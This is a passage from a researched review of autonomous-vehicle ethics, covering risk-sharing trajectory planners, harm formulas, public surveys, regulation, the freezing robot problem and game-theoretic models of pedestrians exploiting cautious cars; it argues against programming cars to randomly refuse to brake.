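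Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, doubt that normal driving involves such conflicts. They argue that a car can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for instance by slowing down near cyclists, and that claims compete only in abnormal conditions such as a risky manoeuvre or an inevitable collision. Whether they are right depends on how much safety each person can claim. The robotaxi can pass and satisfy both the cyclist and the passenger with a cap of 35, but not with a cap of 20, where the cyclist's claim to safety competes with the passenger's wish to keep moving.

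### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, build all three rules into one planner. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and works out the risk that each path poses to every road user it has detected.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they stay within a risk limit.
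3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, and the car begins to follow it.

The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that predicts a most likely path for each road user, with a spread of positions around it. The planner leaves out other sources of error, such as faulty detection. For severity it uses a harm score, H, between 0 and 1, which Geisslinger and colleagues derived from American crash records and the probability of a serious injury. The score for road user A depends mainly on how abruptly a crash with B would change A's speed:

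Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the collision angle. The constants c₀, c₁ and c_area come from the crash data, and c_area reflects the area of impact. If an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.8 metres per second and the car's by 0.24. Pedestrians and cyclists have separate constants because nothing shields them. The model does not account for age, gender or property damage.

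Geisslinger and colleagues define a path's risk to one person as the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along the path. They use the maximum because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. But this means that a car that spends ten seconds beside a cyclist gets the same risk score as one that passes in two, if the worst moment is equally dangerous.

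The planner then combines the risks into a single cost:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M is the worst harm the path could do to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power that can reduce its influence.
- J_R is a discount on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they are breaking a traffic rule.
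- The w's are weights.

With equal weights, the first two terms in the passing example add up to 82.5 in the lane centre, 32.5 at 30 centimetres left and 55 at 60 centimetres left. The third term is the same everywhere, because hitting the cyclist is the worst outcome from any position. The planner would therefore choose 30 centimetres left.

The equality term can make the planner choose a path that is worse for everyone. Suppose the planner adds the average risk to the difference between two people's risks and chooses the path with the lowest score. One path gives them risks of 10 and 25, and another gives both a risk of 30. The first path is better for each of them, but it scores 17.5 + 15 = 32.5, while the second scores 30 + 0 = 30. With two people, the designer can prevent this by giving the difference no more than half the weight of the average risk.

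The responsibility discount also needs correcting. Geisslinger and colleagues give each person a responsibility score r between 0 and 1, and subtract r times that person's risk from the cost. They keep r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts. As printed, however, the risk term J_B is an average, while the discount J_R is a plain sum. With ten road users, J_B includes only a tenth of each person's risk, so the cost would fall as the danger rose for anyone with an r above 0.1. Geisslinger and colleagues plainly intend the opposite, and dividing the discount by the number of road users would fix it.

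### When no path meets the limit

Geisslinger and colleagues call their cap the "maximum acceptable risk". The planner may select a path above the cap only if there is no valid alternative. In their example, overtaking cyclists would exceed the cap but staying behind them would not, so the car stays behind.

When valid paths exist, the planner adds costs for discomfort and slow progress to the cost of risk, so it may choose a riskier path within the limit to avoid a long delay. When none exists, it drops those two costs and minimises the risk cost alone until a valid path appears. The car therefore always has a permitted action, which the no-risk rule could not guarantee. The car can still freeze in a crowd if every way forward exceeds the limit and standing still does not. Geisslinger and colleagues cite this freezing robot problem as the reason a car must accept some risk, but a higher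 limit only makes freezing rarer.

They set no value for the limit and want society to agree on one. They point out that authorities already make such choices implicitly when they weigh danger against traffic flow to set urban speed limits. The planner's limit covers only a few seconds of driving, so it raises the same question of units as any other threshold.

One could derive a limit on acceptable risk from official prices, but it would ignore who gains the time and who bears the danger. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those prices, saving one passenger a minute is worth about 22 cents, which would justify an extra risk of death of 1 in 42 million. If twenty people were waiting, saving each of them a minute would justify a risk of about 1 in 2 million. A cyclist could fairly object to being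 put at greater risk because more people are waiting behind.

### Tests of fairer planners

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from real traffic and some built to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally. They compared this planner with a "selfish" planner that considered only the autonomous vehicle's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

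Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. With the ethical planner, the autonomous vehicle faced about the same risk as with the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The simulated crashes only partly support this, since total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with both planners, though there were few crashes to compare. The evaluation did not cover travel time, so it does not show whether the car was slower with the ethical planner.

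*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the same ideas to a different kind of software, a driving system trained by trial and error. It bases the training penalties on average risk and equality, and compares the resulting system with a selfish version.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) did measure progress in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They object that the earlier planner estimates every risk from the autonomous vehicle's point of view. A car approaching through another driver's blind spot may be able to calculate that it can cut in safely, but the other driver does not know this. Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each encounter, one from the vehicle's own information and one from what the other road user can probably tell about the vehicle's plans. The "egoistic"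 setting minimises the first, the "altruistic" setting the second, and the "collective" setting their average. All three also penalise deviations from the intended path and speed.

The tests covered 547 scenarios at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenes recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the risk to the autonomous vehicle by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put the autonomous vehicle in far more danger without consistently making the others much safer than the collective setting did.

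The average distances travelled show how much this reduced progress. The ranges cover three levels of uncertainty among other road users about what the autonomous vehicle would do.

| Setting | T-junctions | Merges | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 52.3 m | 92.6 m | 109.0 m |
| Collective | 51.7–52.0 m | 91.6–94.2 m | 108.2–109.5 m |
| Altruistic | 46.4–51.2 m | 91.0–99.7 m | 101.4–110.0 m |

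The collective setting reduced the distance travelled by about 1 per cent at T-junctions, where the car tended to let another vehicle through before turning. The altruistic setting reduced it by up to 11 per cent. At merges, a collective car whose movements were easy to predict got slightly further than an egoistic one, and in one example it accelerated into a narrow gap. So, at least in these simulations, being considerate of others need not make a car slow.

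However, the simulated vehicles followed fixed paths, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that predict it are still at an early stage. The fall of up to 22 per cent is in the risk that another driver could judge with limited information, so it does not mean 22 per cent fewer crashes. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) gives a method that represents vehicles as overlapping circles, accounts for the point of impact and runs fast enough for a planner to use while the vehicle is driving.

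Tolksdorf and colleagues also report a 2023 objection by Kirchmair and Paulo that Geisslinger's planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. They do conflict in the passing example, where the position with the lowest total risk differs from the one that shares risk most equally. The weights settle such conflicts, so the designer needs a basis for choosing them.

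### What the public prefers

In December 2021 Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Each person saw one of 29 situations and moved the car sideways with a 99-step slider. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and red bars showed how it grew towards either side. Participants were to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars and sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist. They also asked some participants to imagine riding in the self-driving car.

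On average, participants moved the car from the middle, where a collision was least likely, towards the vehicle with fewer people. They accepted a higher chance of a crash in return for a lower chance of the deadliest one. The shift was modest. According to the fitted trend, an empty self-driving car ended up about 11 steps from the middle when there were five people on one side and one on the other.

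People who imagined being on board moved the car about 8 steps, which is not a statistically significant difference. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, because a 2016 study of unavoidable crashes by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in one that protects them. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because 99 of 108 participants in a follow-up knew that the middle position was the safest for the passenger.

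Cyclists got slightly more room than a lone car occupant, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). A later study of almost 11,000 people in eight countries, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), found very similar preferences everywhere. Most participants weighed severity against probability, and cyclists in every country got no more protection than their greater vulnerability would explain.

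The German sample was less representative than it looks. The preprint of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports that 4,104 people started the survey, but only the 44 per cent who answered two control questions correctly continued. The slider also had no setting for slowing down, and nobody had to wait. The survey therefore shows how people would divide a given risk, but not how much risk they would accept to keep traffic moving.

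Other experiments suggest that people prefer a simple default when a vehicle may crash. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes two online studies by Björn Meder and colleagues. In the first, 872 people read about an autonomous vehicle that suddenly has a pedestrian in its path. The vehicle can brake in its lane or brake while swerving towards a bystander on the sidewalk. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50 per cent or unknown.

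More than 85 per cent of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane, but this fell to about 70 per cent when the danger to the bystander was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the chance of a collision was 20 per cent if the car stayed and 50 per cent if it swerved. Participants still found staying more acceptable when both chances were 50 per cent.

In the second study, 766 people learned the outcome before judging what the car should have done. If the car had stayed in its lane, a collision did not change their views. If it had swerved, about 40 per cent favoured swerving when it hit no one, but fewer than 20 per cent did when it hit someone. A company that programs its cars to swerve can therefore expect more blame after a collision than one that programs them to stay in their lane.

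The two sets of results are compatible. Moving slightly within a lane shifts a small risk among vehicles that are already side by side, whereas swerving onto a sidewalk seriously endangers someone who was not involved. Braking in the lane also has a practical advantage, because the car does not have to estimate what would happen if it swerved. But the participants were judging an emergency and were told nothing about traffic behind the car, so their answers do not support a rule that a car should stop whenever it is unsure. Such a rule would make it stop often in city traffic.

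Krügel (2024), in a dissertation also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, collects objections to using such surveys as moral guidance. They record what people prefer but not why, the preferences may be prejudiced, and most participants have little experience of autonomous vehicles. Krügel replies that citizens take part in traffic and should have a say in how it distributes risk. This is a good reason to find out whether people would resent a rule, but a weaker reason to copy the average slider position into a planner.

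### What public bodies require

Public bodies have mostly set standards for the result and let manufacturers choose the weights in the decision rules. The best-known standard comes from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which held in 2017 that the state should license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). If they do, the commission said, risks that engineers cannot remove may be acceptable. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission added that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. It also wanted cars to reduce existing inequalities in risk, for instance by adapting their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

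Neither body settled how positive the balance must be. Koopman and Widen mention Kalra and Groves's argument for allowing cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They also cite 2018 research by Liu and others (not the Michigan team), in which people considered cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

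Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025.

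Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) that European Union law leaves the technical requirements for vehicles to detailed Commission acts or United Nations regulations. The Commission's 2022 act on fully automated vehicles sets requirements for a wide range of conditions, whereas older vehicle rules set a test with a few fixed conditions. It also lets authorities retest cars that are already on sale. The act requires vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk and suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That limit is a hundred times less strict than Mobileye's target, but four to five times lower than the rate for American vehicles.

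| Source of the standard | Safety standard | Must the car keep traffic moving? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Less harm than human driving | No separate duty | Advice |
| EU expert group, 2020 | No category of road user worse off | No separate duty | Advice |
| Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | As safe as a careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall | Only through the comparison with a competent driver | Law; government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
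| EU rules on fully automated vehicles, 2022 | No unreasonable risk | Yes, it must adapt to traffic and avoid disrupting the flow | In force |
| UN regulations, 2026 | At least as good as a competent human driver | Yes, it must not disrupt traffic unreasonably | Approved in June; governments normally have six months to object |

Comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers can also be an argument against overcaution. British examiners can fail a learner for undue hesitation, so a car that waits at an empty junction does not drive as a competent person would.

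The European rules require a car not to disrupt traffic and to give human life the highest priority. If any risk to life outweighed any delay, the duty not to disrupt traffic would almost never affect a decision. The two requirements are therefore compatible only if the car may treat some remaining risk as reasonable and then consider the traffic behind it, much as Geisslinger's planner does below its risk limit. The rules suggest a number for deaths but none for delay, so an authority can more easily prove that a car is dangerous than that it is overcautious.

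### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen argue that a positive balance of risks, which is an average, is necessary but insufficient. They imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a system that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The public may not accept such a system, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

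The average can mislead in other ways. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A car that drives only on quiet roads in good weather could therefore look much safer than the average human without driving any better. They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds driving software that causes some. The car may still be safer than older human-driven cars, but it would be even safer with a person driving and the emergency braking left on.

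Defenders of the average reply that the lives saved belong to people too, and that waiting for a system with no such flaws lets avoidable deaths continue. A more theoretical defence is based on risky choices in aggregate. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, points out that someone facing a single gamble may have good reason to play safe, while someone writing a rule for millions of gambles can expect the results to come out close to the average. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* holds that risk neutrality (judging options by their expected results alone) appears justified when choices are viewed in aggregate.

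This is a sound defence of counting expected deaths across a fleet, but it does not address the complaint about who dies. Software flaws do not even out over millions of trips the way luck does. If a car is bad at recognising cyclists, it will keep hitting them, and a larger fleet will hit more.

However, a strict ban on making any group worse off would go too far, for much the same reason as the no-risk rule. Road users can be grouped in endless ways, so even a change that saves thousands of lives will leave some group slightly worse off, such as people who cross a certain street at dusk. A workable rule has to specify in advance which groups it covers, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and road workers, and how large an increase in risk counts.

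Even then, the evidence accumulates slowly. Koopman and Widen give the American road death rate as one per 74 million miles. If a group accounts for a tenth of those deaths, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 7.4 billion miles before anyone could expect ten deaths in that group. They therefore want regulators to examine how the cars behave as well as how many people die. A car that rolls through stop signs is driving negligently, whatever the fleet's death rate. And if cars keep crashing at emergency scenes, Koopman and Widen expect public pressure to force a repair before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there.

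## Yielding to pedestrians and other drivers

The freezing robot problem, in which a vehicle comes to a standstill among people, has two causes. The software may predict that other people will take up all the space ahead, so that no path looks safe. Or people may learn that the vehicle always gives way, so they stop giving way to it.

### When predicted paths fill the street

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examined why robots stop once a crowd becomes complex enough. Instead of stopping, a robot may make needless evasive movements.

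Suppose a car is driving slowly along a shared street 8 metres wide while five people walk towards it. Each person is half a metre wide, and the software's forecast of their sideways position may be off by 30 centimetres to either side for every second ahead. One second from now, each person could be anywhere in a band 1.1 metres wide, and the five bands cover at most 5.5 metres of the street. After two seconds, the bands are 1.7 metres wide and can cover the whole street. Every path then crosses someone's band, so the car stops.

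Trautman and Krause found that better forecasts of individual paths would do little to solve the problem. Even with perfect forecasts, a car could not fit between the five people, who would be only about 90 centimetres apart if they spread out evenly. The problem arises because the planner forecasts each person's path as if the car were not there. People often step aside for one another, and most would step aside for a slow car.

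The remedy is to predict the movements of the people and the vehicle together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a statistical model of people and a robot cooperating to avoid collisions, and tested it in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner with such a model can choose a path that is blocked now but will open as people adjust. A small robot risks little by relying on this prediction, since it can stop almost at once if somebody fails to move. A car needs more room to stop, so its planner must also keep a safe alternative available.

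*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that prepare one plan in case the other party yields and another in case they do not. Both plans begin with the same movement. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 30 metres from a point where another car may cross its path. It needs 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it can continue for 1.75 seconds before it has to choose. A planner that prepared only for the worst might start braking at once. The method helps if the other driver's intention becomes clear in that time, which is less likely in a crowd where new people keep arriving.

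Planners can also tolerate more risk in the later parts of a plan, where forecasts are poorest. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works on many kinds of robots, describes one method that does this. The robot still avoids imminent collisions, but it doesn't abandon a route because somebody might be in the way in five seconds.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, measured freezing directly, using a small simulated robot in an arena 3 metres square. They trained its software by trial and error among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21. The training penalised the robot for coming too close to people, but reduced the penalty as the crowd around it grew, because otherwise standing still would have seemed the best choice in a dense crowd. They compared the result with ORCA, a geometric method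 that searches for a collision-free speed and direction, and with the same learning software without the closeness penalty. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

| Planner | 11 pedestrians | 17 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 96.2% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Same software, no penalty for closeness | 95.8% | 92.6% | 79.6% |
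| ORCA | 95.2% | 87.8% | 74.8% |

The new planner's robot was almost stationary for less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas ORCA froze more often as the crowd thickened, even though it had the exact position and speed of every pedestrian. The new planner reached the goal in more than 98 per cent of runs at every crowd density, but in the densest crowd its robot bumped into somebody on the way in more than one run in ten. That collision rate might be tolerable for a light delivery robot, but not for a car.

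### When people learn that the car will stop

Joint prediction does not remove the second cause of freezing. If people have learned to push in front of a car, an accurate model will predict that they won't yield, and the car will still stop.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball imagines the city centres of 2050 gridlocked despite the promise that automation would end congestion. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball then worked, the research suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around vehicles designed to avoid risk. The vehicles' slowness in towns may put buyers off, but it may also encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre might therefore welcome this slowness, even though a robotaxi company would fear it.

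There is little evidence of how often people exploit such vehicles. A November 2018 consultation paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission cites a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. If each obstruction delayed a minibus by 30 seconds, the minibuses lost about 0.3 per cent of their time. The rate could rise as people learn how the vehicles behave, or fall once the novelty wears off.

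Stopping distance also limits how much people can exploit a car that yields. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 19 metres to stop, so it will hit somebody who steps out 10 metres ahead, whatever its decision rule. Most pedestrians know this and do not try. Pushing in is safe only when the car is slow or far away, so autonomous cars are most likely to freeze in car parks, on shopping streets and at busy crosswalks.

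To exploit an automated car's caution, pedestrians must also be able to recognise that it is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people may still wait if they cannot tell who or what is driving. That uncertainty protects automated cars that look like any other from being exploited, but today's robotaxis are easy to recognise.

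Drivers can exploit a cautious car too, for example by cutting into the gap ahead of it. Under RSS, a car may take the right of way only when others give it, so it has to let them in. In the earlier example, with a gap of 40 metres at 20 metres per second, a car that lets in one 5-metre vehicle and then restores its gap falls back by up to 45 metres, a delay of just over two seconds. Ten such drivers would delay it by less than half a minute. Freezing is more likely at a junction or a merge, where the car has to wait for a driver to let it in and each one can refuse.

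### The game of Chicken

Game theorists study such contests with the game of Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a car and a pedestrian will reach the same spot at the same moment, and each must choose whether to go or yield without knowing the other's choice. Whoever yields is delayed by T seconds, and whoever goes while the other yields is not delayed. A crash is as bad as a delay of C seconds, where C is the longest delay a person would accept to avoid a crash.

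If the car goes with probability p, a pedestrian who goes has an expected cost of p × C, while one who yields always loses T. The two are equal when

p = T / C

The same reasoning applies to the car if both sides stand to lose the same amounts. When each goes with probability T/C, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that yielding costs 5 seconds and a crash costs 500,000 seconds, or about six days.

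| How often the car goes regardless | Pedestrian's expected cost of going | Cost of yielding | Better choice for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 s | 5 s | Go |
| 1 time in 200,000 | 2.5 s | 5 s | Go |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 5 s | 5 s | Either |
| 1 time in 50,000 | 10 s | 5 s | Yield |

If an autonomous car always yields, a pedestrian does best by always crossing, and so does everyone behind them. Even a tiny chance that the car will not stop would change this.

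However, the equilibrium doesn't help the passenger. If the car refuses to yield 1 time in 100,000, it loses 5 seconds on average whichever choice it makes, the same as if it always yielded. It saves time only if its owner commits to a slightly higher rate of refusal, pedestrians know about that rate, and the car can detect them waiting and drive on. If pedestrians didn't know about it, the policy would hurt people without deterring them.

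### Chicken in many moves

Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can watch the other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore introduces Sequential Chicken, a game in which the two sides make a series of choices as they approach each other.

1. The model divides each path into squares, numbered by their distance from the collision point.
2. On each turn, both sides choose at the same moment to move one square (slow) or two (fast).
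3. If both are on square 0 or 1 at the same time, they collide, and both pay the crash cost. Each turn also costs time.
4. The software works backwards from the possible endings. Once it knows what each ending costs, it can find the equilibrium one turn earlier, then the turn before that.

Each side chooses at random whether to slow on a given turn, and the chance that it slows rises towards one half as the two get closer. Once one has slowed and the other has not, the faster one passes first.

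The figure of one half comes from the last few squares. If both sides are on square 3 and both move fast, they land on square 1 and collide. If both move slowly, they land on square 2, from which every combination of moves ends in a collision. They avoid a collision only if exactly one slows. They have no way to agree on which one, so each slows about half the time, and about half of the encounters that get this far end in a crash.

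The model leaves out stopping so that every game ends. A real car would stop, so the final moments are far more dangerous in the model than they need to be. The model is more useful for the earlier part of the approach, where slowing down or keeping speed serves as a signal.

### The 2026 experiment

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with people and a physical automated vehicle. They used OpenPodcar2, a small one-person research vehicle, and limited it to 0.2 metres per second. Each of the 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. To match the vehicle's slow speed, the volunteers had to place one foot on every floor tile, which cut their walking speed to less than a third of normal.

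Every half second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If so, it chose "fast" or "slow" (half speed) at random, using the model's probabilities. Soni and Fox had to hide pedestrians from the standard collision-avoidance software, which would otherwise have interfered. A safety operator on board held down a switch throughout, and releasing it stopped the vehicle immediately.

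Pedestrians eventually went first in 57 per cent of the 572 recorded moments of conflict, and the vehicle in 43 per cent. Pedestrians were more likely to have slowed down the closer they came without the vehicle yielding, much as the model predicts. Within the last metre, though, nearly all of them yielded, while the model predicted that only half would.

The 57 per cent figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the test procedure pushes the result towards an even split. After each crossing, the operator moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the vehicle had, to produce as many close contests as possible.

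The best-fitting crash cost was only 3 seconds, which would literally mean that people would rather be hit than wait four seconds. Soni and Fox do not take it literally, because a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second would hardly hurt anyone, the participants knew that somebody could stop it, and the model counts an uncomfortably close approach as a crash. In three cases the operator had to stop the vehicle, and the participants said afterwards that they were deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive otherwise.

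Earlier experiments suggest that the crash cost depends largely on the setting. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports a crash cost of about 3 seconds for pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, but an almost infinite one for people facing a car in virtual reality. Soni and Fox describe their study as the first real-world validation of the virtual-reality work. It supports the model's general pattern of yielding, but its fitted crash cost agrees with the laboratory result rather than the virtual-reality one.

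The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it cannot show that the threat made people give way. The software treated a crash as equivalent to losing 100 seconds. In the one-move game, where yielding loses 1 second, that car would go instead of yielding 1 time in 100. Someone who considered a crash only as bad as losing 3 seconds would yield only if the car went more than 1 time in 3. Participants may have yielded out of politeness or habit, or because something was rolling towards them.

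### Whether a car may keep a threat

Fox and colleagues argued in 2018 that an automated vehicle cannot make any progress without some chance of causing a collision. That claim is too strong for ordinary roads, where braking distance already deters people from stepping out, but the argument is stronger in a crowd. The law commissions point out that a human driver with right of way may edge forward on a busy shopping street, accepting a small risk of touching somebody. They also report a fear that groups of pedestrians could surround an automated vehicle and trap its passengers.

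A defender of the threat can add that human drivers already pose a similar one. People wait at the kerb partly because a driver might be distracted, and society allows those drivers on the road. If the threat works perfectly, it also hurts nobody, because everyone yields.

But not everyone will respond to it. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a day and meets ten pedestrians on each trip, and 1 per cent of them step out whatever the car does, because they are children, drunk, or looking at a phone. That is 100,000 people a day, and if the cars fail to yield to 1 in 50,000 of them, they will hit two people a day.

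The threat could be much smaller if people valued their lives as highly as the official figures do. At the American values cited earlier, $9.4 million for a death and $13.30 for an hour, a fatal crash is equivalent to losing about 2.5 billion seconds. To deter somebody from saving 5 seconds, the car would have to keep going only about 1 time in 500 million, and the same fleet would hit one unresponsive person every 14 years. But no pedestrian could tell that rate from zero by experience, and at a rate high enough to notice, the cars would injure far too many people. The company would therefore have to advertise the lower rate, and people would have to believe the advertisement.

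The threat is also objectionable because of how it works. A risk threshold lets a car drive when some danger remains, but the car still brakes for anyone it sees. Under the threat, the software draws a random number and, for certain numbers, does not brake for a person it has detected. This is close to Russian roulette, which Smith's normic account forbids however low the odds. The threat also breaches the duty of care that D'Amato and colleagues want a car to keep towards every road user, including one who is breaking the rules.

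Camara and Fox themselves call deliberately provoked crashes undesirable and unethical, and warn that a court might treat a programmed death as premeditated. They also find that the model favours whichever side has less to lose in a crash. Heavy vehicles would therefore gain priority because they are dangerous, which might encourage people to buy them.

The case against programming cars to refuse to brake therefore seems decisive. A company can still let its cars approach confidently, as long as they keep enough room to stop.

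### Edging forward and other alternatives

Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare crash with a frequent but minor penalty, the discomfort people feel when something comes too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the outer edge of a person's "personal zone" at 1.2 metres. If the car enters that zone, the pedestrian has a reason to move even if a collision is impossible.

How close the car can safely come depends on its speed. Two distances matter:

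stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2 · b)

escape distance = v · w / u

A car cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian who stays put within its stopping distance, which depends on its speed, response time and braking rate. A pedestrian beyond the escape distance, which depends on the car's speed and width and the pedestrian's walking speed, has time to walk clear. Camara and Fox call the range between these two distances the trust zone, where the pedestrian depends on the car to brake.

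A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 0.6 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, so it can enter a pedestrian's personal zone and still be certain to stop in time. From 5 metres per second it needs about 4 metres, and coming any closer would risk a collision. Edging forward is therefore reasonable at walking pace but becomes a real threat at even moderate speeds.

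Some people have good reasons for standing in the road. The law commissions mention a group gathered round a casualty, and note that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic forbids cutting across processions and supervised lines of schoolchildren. Software may not recognise such scenes. One suggestion put to the commissions was to let a vehicle edge forward only if a person inside takes responsibility for it, but that is a lot to ask of a robotaxi passenger. Edging forward would also cause the same discomfort to somebody who walks slowly as to somebody blocking the car for fun.

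Human drivers signal with eye contact, hand gestures and flashing lights, which an automated car cannot easily copy, but it can signal through its movement. It can slow down early and visibly to show pedestrians that they can cross, or hold a steady speed from a distance to show that they should wait. In Camara and Fox's virtual-reality tests, people preferred a car that made its decisions quickly. Displaying a message that the car has seen them may reassure nervous pedestrians, but it may also encourage bold ones to push in.

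Camara and Fox list harsher penalties under discussion, including horns, jets of water and public shaming on video screens. They report that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether deliberately inflicting even small harms on the public is legal, and compare the practice with Facebook's much-criticised experiment of showing some users sad news without their consent. A horn is at least a warning that people already understand, while a jet of water punishes someone based on a sensor reading, without giving them a chance to explain.

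The police can deal with the worst cases. In England and Wales it is an offence to obstruct a highway wilfully, and the law commissions think this covers standing in front of an automated vehicle to block it. The offence would not necessarily cover stepping out and making the vehicle stop briefly, but hundreds of people doing this would keep a car from moving along a shopping street.

Road design is a better way to address that problem. A crossing signal gives pedestrians and cars separate turns, so a car does not have to negotiate with each person who arrives. Local authorities can also keep automated vehicles out of crowded streets or give them separate lanes. Where pedestrians fill a street all day, it may be sensible to exclude cars altogether.

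### Whether cars should drive more like people

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids question the usual assumption behind advice to make automated cars bolder, which is that they should copy human drivers. They trace the difficulty to different driving styles. Designers program automated cars to follow rules strictly and to optimise safety, fuel use and travel time, while human drivers settle for driving well enough and bend the rules when it suits them. Automated cars and human drivers also mispredict each other. For example, a driver may expect the automated car ahead to start rolling and run into it when it keeps waiting. Most of the early crashes involving automated cars, in 2015, were of this kind, with conventional cars hitting slow-moving automated ones from behind.

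Nyholm and Smids accept that cars could copy some human habits, but not immoral or illegal ones. Their main example is speeding, which exposes others to more risk than society has agreed to accept. By this standard, a car could reasonably learn to creep forward at a four-way stop to signal that it is about to go, but it should not learn to frighten pedestrians off a crosswalk where they have priority, even if many drivers do.

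They add two options that engineers tend to overlook. One is to have a person in the car help with situations that the software handles badly, if an ordinary driver can manage the task, though this would not help an empty robotaxi. The other is to make people drive more like automated cars by fitting conventional cars with speed limiters, alcohol locks or collision warnings.

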